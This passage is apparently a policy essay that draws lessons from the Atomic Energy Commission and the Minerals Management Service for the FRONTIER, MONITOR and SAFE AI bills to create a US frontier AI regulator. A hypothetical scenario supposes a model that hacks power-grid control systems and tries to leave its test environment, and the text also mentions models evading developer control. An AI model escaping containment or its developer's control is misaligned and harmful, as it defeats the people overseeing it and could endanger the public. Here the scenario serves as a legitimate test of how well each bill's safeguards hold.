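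The order is less convincing about the disaster itself. Burgum wrote that reviews had mainly blamed the companies' operational failures, not the organization of MMS. The companies did make the fatal mistakes, but the national commission also found that the government had failed to provide the oversight that might have prevented them. Former investigators have warned that the merger could weaken that oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Democratic lawmakers asked for an investigation of the plan before Burgum signed the order (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

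In August the merged agency proposed easing the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The Department of the Interior said the changes would maintain strong safety oversight. Anchondo (2026) notes in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* that this was the Trump administration's second attempt. The first was in 2020, when the bureaus were still separate, so the merger doesn't explain the proposal.

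The agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced that month that he was leaving for Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Halliburton had supplied the cement for the Macondo well.

### Was the dual mandate to blame?

The dual mandate may not explain everything that went wrong at the AEC and MMS. One way to check is to ask whether a separate safety agency with the same budget and staff would have done better.

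| What went wrong | Most direct cause | Would separation have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor developers controlled the AEC's money for safety tests | Dual mandate | Yes |
| The AEC kept the estimate of 45,000 deaths private | Dual mandate, and fear that people would misread it | Probably |
| MMS had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 Gulf facilities | Lack of money | Not without more money |
| MMS had no rule on negative-pressure tests | Lack of expertise | Not by itself |
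| MMS dropped its plan for more accident data | Industry and White House pressure | Probably not |
| The NRC let Davis-Besse postpone its inspection | Concern about the owner's costs | No, the NRC was already separate |

On this reading, the dual mandate did more harm at the AEC than at MMS. The AEC had the country's best reactor experts and plenty of money, but it neglected or withheld research that might have hurt its industry. MMS often tried to do the right thing but lacked the people or the political support. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* links the breakup of MMS to public and political views about how to balance oil, revenue and the environment. If those views also shaped how MMS behaved before the spill, reorganizing the agency could not have changed much.

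The causes partly overlap, though. The government could easily have paid for 55 more inspectors. At $150,000 each (an invented figure), they would have cost about $8 million a year, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the revenue MMS collected. But the National Commission found that no congressional committee was responsible for overseeing offshore safety separately from the conflicting aim of producing oil and royalties. Congress, which set the agency's budget, thus had the same dual mandate, and splitting the agency did not change that.

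Expertise is also a partial exception. Studies for MMS in the early 2000s warned that blowout preventers, the giant valves meant to seal a runaway well, might fail to cut through the drill pipe. The agency knew of this risk but didn't act on it firmly enough.

### What this suggests for AI

The AEC's history suggests that an AI testing institute with a duty to support innovation will keep testing but will have trouble dealing with unwelcome results. The warning signs would be a director who can't choose the experiments, or findings kept private because they might alarm customers. CAISI already shows the second, although the order to stop its reports seems to have come from the White House. An independent research budget and a legal duty to publish, like the one Congress imposed in 1957, would help more than removing the word "innovation" from the institute's mission.

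MMS is a better guide to what may happen to a regulator with real powers and few engineers. That regulator will probably leave the hardest technical questions to the companies, which understand them best. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already do this by letting each developer write its own safety framework. Most people may not notice the gaps until an accident, as with the missing rule on negative-pressure tests. Good reporting of near misses is the least expensive protection, but the oil industry succeeded in blocking it. That is a reason to worry that New York and California require reports of only a narrow list of incidents.

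The complaint about the NRC's delays is much weaker when applied to testing institutes, which can't delay a model. It applies better to the EU AI Office, which can restrict a model that people find useful.

If politicians want a regulator to consider innovation, the wording of that duty matters. A careful regulator can meet a duty to avoid unnecessary limits, like the one in the ADVANCE Act, by hiring enough reviewers and setting clear deadlines. Britain's growth duty is similarly mild. A target for how much the industry should expand is riskier, because the regulator can miss it by rejecting applications that it should reject.

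## Bills for a new US regulator and how each would protect it

The three main proposals for a federal AI regulator would all put it in the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in Transformer, compares them. Each bill would set up a system for evaluating frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had to rely on export law for that power in June 2026.

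Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three bills, on July 23 as a shorter successor to their Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, backed by Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah.

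The bills differ most in what a company must do before it releases a model. Under MONITOR, it would need the government's approval, and private auditors would do the testing. Under SAFE, the model would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators working inside the company would test it before even internal use. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards and relies on emergency orders and private auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations.

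### The protections compared

The FRONTIER entries marked "July" come from the bill's first version, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) and a summary by PolicyRisk. Trahan's revision may have changed them. A dash marks a point that is still unclear from news coverage of the bills.

| Protection | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
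| Who appoints the head | The Commerce Secretary (July) | – | – |
| Who can dismiss the head | – | – | – |
| Source of money | – | – | – |
| Duty to publish | Companies publish safety frameworks (July); the regulator's own findings – | – | – |
| Duty to act at a danger threshold | "Imminent catastrophic risk" permits emergency orders (July); whether it ever requires one – | A model can't go on sale without approval; grounds for refusal – | Models must meet government standards; whether the Secretary must block one that fails – |
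| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, the Commerce Secretary |
| Inspectors inside companies | No government testers; private auditors | No government testers; private auditors | Yes, government evaluators |
| Outside review | Yearly audits; Congress's auditors watch the supply of private ones (July) | Private auditors | – |
| Time before powers begin | – | – | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

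There are many dashes partly because the bills are new. But the sponsors have also given much more attention to the regulator's powers over companies than to protecting it from politicians. If the final texts fund the new regulator through yearly appropriations, it will start in the same position as CAISI. A charge on large developers, like New York's, is an obvious alternative to yearly appropriations.

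Under FRONTIER's July version, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the head of the regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Most under secretaries need Senate approval, but this one would not. Skipping that step would fill the post faster, which matters after the turnover at CAISI in 2026. However, senators could not question a nominee in public about publishing unwelcome results or refusing a White House request. Whoever appoints an official can normally dismiss them too, so an Under Secretary who angered the Secretary might soon be removed.

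According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE would give some of its strongest powers to CAISI. Unless the final act also replaces the mission that Lutnick wrote, the center would have a true dual mandate, with the power to police the companies it is supposed to help.

### Wording on innovation

The sponsors all talk about innovation. Obernolte wanted FRONTIER to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Beyer hopes for "an age of responsible AI innovation" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Such statements don't bind a regulator, although a company's lawyers might quote them in court.

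One definition in FRONTIER's July version could matter much more because it lets a model pass for being useful, although it doesn't mention innovation. The auditors would judge whether a company has reduced a model's danger enough "to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but might contribute to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3 percent, the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. The break-even point is 2 percent, and no auditor can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. The benefits are easier to argue about because the company can point to customers and sales forecasts. The auditor could count either the model's total benefits or only its improvement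 over the model it replaces. If that improvement is worth $2 billion, the break-even chance falls to 0.2 percent.

There is a good argument for weighing a model's benefits, because every capable model carries some risk, and a rule that ignored benefits would either ban all of them or depend on an arbitrary limit. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they have trial results for both, and a patient who takes the risk of a drug usually gets its benefit, while the people harmed by a misused AI model may never have used it.

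The test applies to the auditors' assessments. The Commerce Secretary's emergency orders instead require an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the July summary defines as one that is "present or impending". An auditor could therefore pass a model that the Secretary later suspends.

### A dangerous model that the White House wants released

Suppose one of these bills is fully in force. Testers find that a new model from a leading American company can break into power companies' control systems without help, and that it sometimes leaves its test environment to try. The company says a new filter solves the problem. The White House wants the model on sale before a Chinese rival releases a similar one.

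Under FRONTIER, a private auditor makes the finding. Companies release models more often than the yearly audits, so a model might already be on sale when it is audited. The auditor then has to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risk, and a company with a strong sales forecast could win that argument. If the auditor judges the danger imminent, the July version calls for a "mandatory IVO referral", which probably means the auditor must pass the case to the government.

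The White House can intervene once the government has the case. The Under Secretary can decide that the danger is serious but not imminent, or the Secretary can issue no emergency order. Since FRONTIER has no binding safety standard, the company can then sell the model legally. Nobody in government has to sign anything, so there may be no document for Congress to request.

Underfunding this regulator would have a slower effect. Companies need their audits whatever the government's budget is, so the audits would continue. But the Under Secretary also licenses the auditors and polices their conflicts of interest, and an office without staff would do both badly. The July version offers some protection, because the Government Accountability Office would monitor whether there are enough auditors. The White House can't order that office to stop, because it works for Congress.

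Under MONITOR, the company can't release the model until the government approves it, so an official who does nothing keeps the model off the market. To get it released, the White House needs an official to approve it despite the auditor's finding. That may take only one phone call, but the approval will have the official's name on it, and officials may hesitate to sign if they expect a hearing after an accident.

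A budget cut at MONITOR's regulator would delay approvals, and the companies waiting for them would probably lobby for the agency to get more money. They might also lobby for a deadline after which approval is automatic, so that a staff shortage would help them rather than delay them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found this weakness in a blueprint from OpenAI that would let companies release a model if the government's tests took too long. It said the requirement in that plan "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

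Under SAFE, government evaluators would probably find the problem earliest, because they would test the model before the company's own staff could use it widely. They would also see the raw results, so the company would find it harder to hide or soften them. But the evaluators work for the government, so the White House could press their managers to change the finding. It could also ask for a looser safety standard or tell the Secretary not to block the release. The bill provides civil penalties if the model violates the standard, but a department that had just let the model through would be unlikely to seek them.

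SAFE is also vulnerable to budget cuts. The regulator would have to pay a team of government evaluators inside each leading company every year, whereas a private auditor can charge a company more when the work grows. With half the money, the regulator might cover only half the companies, or send evaluators who can't follow what the engineers are doing.

SAFE has one protection that doesn't depend on the Commerce Department, which is to hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a model escaped and shut down a power company, the company could sue the developer, and the White House couldn't call off the lawsuit. A developer that expects such a suit might delay releasing a model even after the government has cleared it. Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. It may also not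 apply when a customer deliberately uses the model for an attack, since the model would then be doing what its user intended.

State law is another safeguard under all three bills, because none of them would override stronger state laws. If a federal official cleared a model, New York's attorney general could still sue. But neither New York nor California can currently forbid a release just because a model is dangerous.

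In each case the decision belongs to a department whose Secretary the President can dismiss at any time. After the Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC, Congress probably couldn't put such a decision outside the President's control. But a bill could still make overruling the testers more embarrassing by requiring the Secretary to send Congress their report and a written reason within a few days of clearing a model the testers considered too dangerous. Congress did something similar in 1957, when it required the Atomic Energy Commission to publish its safety advisers' reports.

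### Objections from industry

Companies have mostly stopped opposing any federal law and now argue about what it should contain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers and that Politico obtained in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws.

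FRONTIER's July version and Anthropic's draft use nearly the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's list of causes is narrower and leaves out chemical weapons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. This is plausible, because Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic gave no reason. The letter is also the best argument for Anthropic's approach, since a written threshold would force officials to state a reason that a court could check. Anthropic had lost two products because of the letter, so it had commercial as well as principled grounds for wanting a limit.

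Supporters of private auditing argue that a government agency will always be behind the technology. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised FRONTIER's July version for creating "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Private firms can pay engineers more than CAISI does, and they don't lose their income when Congress cuts a budget.

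The small size of the market weakens this argument. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier companies and suggests that government tests could be faster and more independent than a new auditing industry. If five companies buy equal shares of all audits, an auditor known for strictness could lose a fifth of its possible business by upsetting one of them. Private auditors can also come under political pressure, because they need a federal license from officials who work for the Commerce Secretary.

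The administration is already creating demand for auditors without a law. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Many of those auditors would presumably apply for licenses if FRONTIER or MONITOR passed.

### Objections from safety groups

In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups sent Senate leaders its minimum demands in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The groups wanted binding safety standards set by the government rather than companies, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws.

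All three bills now seem to meet the third demand, a big change since the summer. The Great American AI Act would have overridden many state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thought its preemption made it harmful overall. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the bill would replace state action with federal oversight that did not yet exist, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. FRONTIER's July version kept narrower preemption, covering new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

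Dropping preemption probably lost the bill Republican support, because many companies and Republicans wanted a single national rulebook in return for accepting a regulator. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, and some preemption may return if he rejoins the bill.

FRONTIER still fails the coalition's first demand because it has no binding federal standards. SAFE meets that demand and goes further by letting CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They object mainly to the 18-month wait for most of SAFE's measures. In the year and a half before December 2026, CAISI went from testing models for NIST to taking part in disputes over whether companies could sell them. If a regulator begins with rules written 18 months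 earlier, those rules may describe the wrong tests.

The delay would also give the regulator the time it needs to write standards and hire evaluators. Hiring can be slow, as it has been at New York's AI office. Congress could let the evaluators start work as soon as the regulator hires them and have the penalties take effect later.

### Fear of an unaccountable agency

In March 2026 the White House told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that in June the White House was still skeptical of strict requirements on companies. People who distrust new agencies worry that officials will keep expanding their own powers and that voters won't be able to remove them.

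The three bills put the regulator under a Secretary who answers to the President, so they give this worry less basis than an independent commission would. They give more reason to fear that an accountable official will play favorites. Limits on the growth of a model's capabilities could decide which company leads the industry. If the final text of SAFE let CAISI set different limits for different companies, a White House could favor friendly companies without banning anything. Emergency orders carry a similar risk. Under FRONTIER's July version, violating one could bring a fine of up to $10 million and criminal charges.

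SAFE's sponsors promise "due process", which usually means notice, reasons and a chance to appeal. Those rights would protect companies from an overly strict regulator but wouldn't protect the public from a lenient one, because no company would appeal against permission to sell its model.

### What the elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counted 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, with ten seats missing from the count, and a Senate majority of 55 to 44. Pending bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, about a month after Schiff introduced MONITOR, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

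Committee leaders and House leaders decide which bills get a vote, and Democrats will now hold those posts. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared a House committee, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to lead it. Her own plan sets out six principles on catastrophic risks and other harms (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Lawmakers may therefore end up using the three existing bills to draft a fourth.

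Democrats alone still can't pass a bill to create a regulator. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so at least five Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats' counted seats fall short by 34 in the House and 12 in the Senate, so about one in five House Republicans and more than a quarter of Republican senators would have to vote against the President. SAFE has one Republican backer so far.

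President Trump might not veto every version. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalize what his administration already does, although a White House official denied in June that companies need its permission. A licensing law would give the administration a stronger legal basis than private letters under export law. The White House would probably ask for wide discretion and few duties to publish, while Democrats would want the reverse.

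Timing is also a problem for the Democrats. A strong regulator created in 2027 would answer to Trump's Commerce Secretary, whose department Democrats are preparing to investigate. If Trump signed SAFE at the start of July 2027, most of its measures would take effect at the start of January 2029, less than three weeks before he leaves office. His administration would hold the emergency powers for those 18 months, choose the first evaluators and write the first standards. Democrats could respond by writing detailed safeguards into the law, as McNollgast believed their predecessors did in 1946.

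The election may not have given Congress a mandate for these bills. WilmerHale reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on AI, but on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. More voters care about those subjects than about a licensing system for frontier models. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that the Chamber of Progress, a tech policy coalition, wants the new Congress to set such standards but also hopes it will focus on consumer protection and access to AI's benefits. But a poll for Transformer found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down.

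Democrats can investigate the existing center without the President's signature. WilmerHale expects them to ask how the center's mission has changed, what it is testing now, and how leadership and staff changes have affected its independence. With committee majorities, they can subpoena the instruction to pause the center's reports and whatever the center wrote about Fable before Lutnick's letter.
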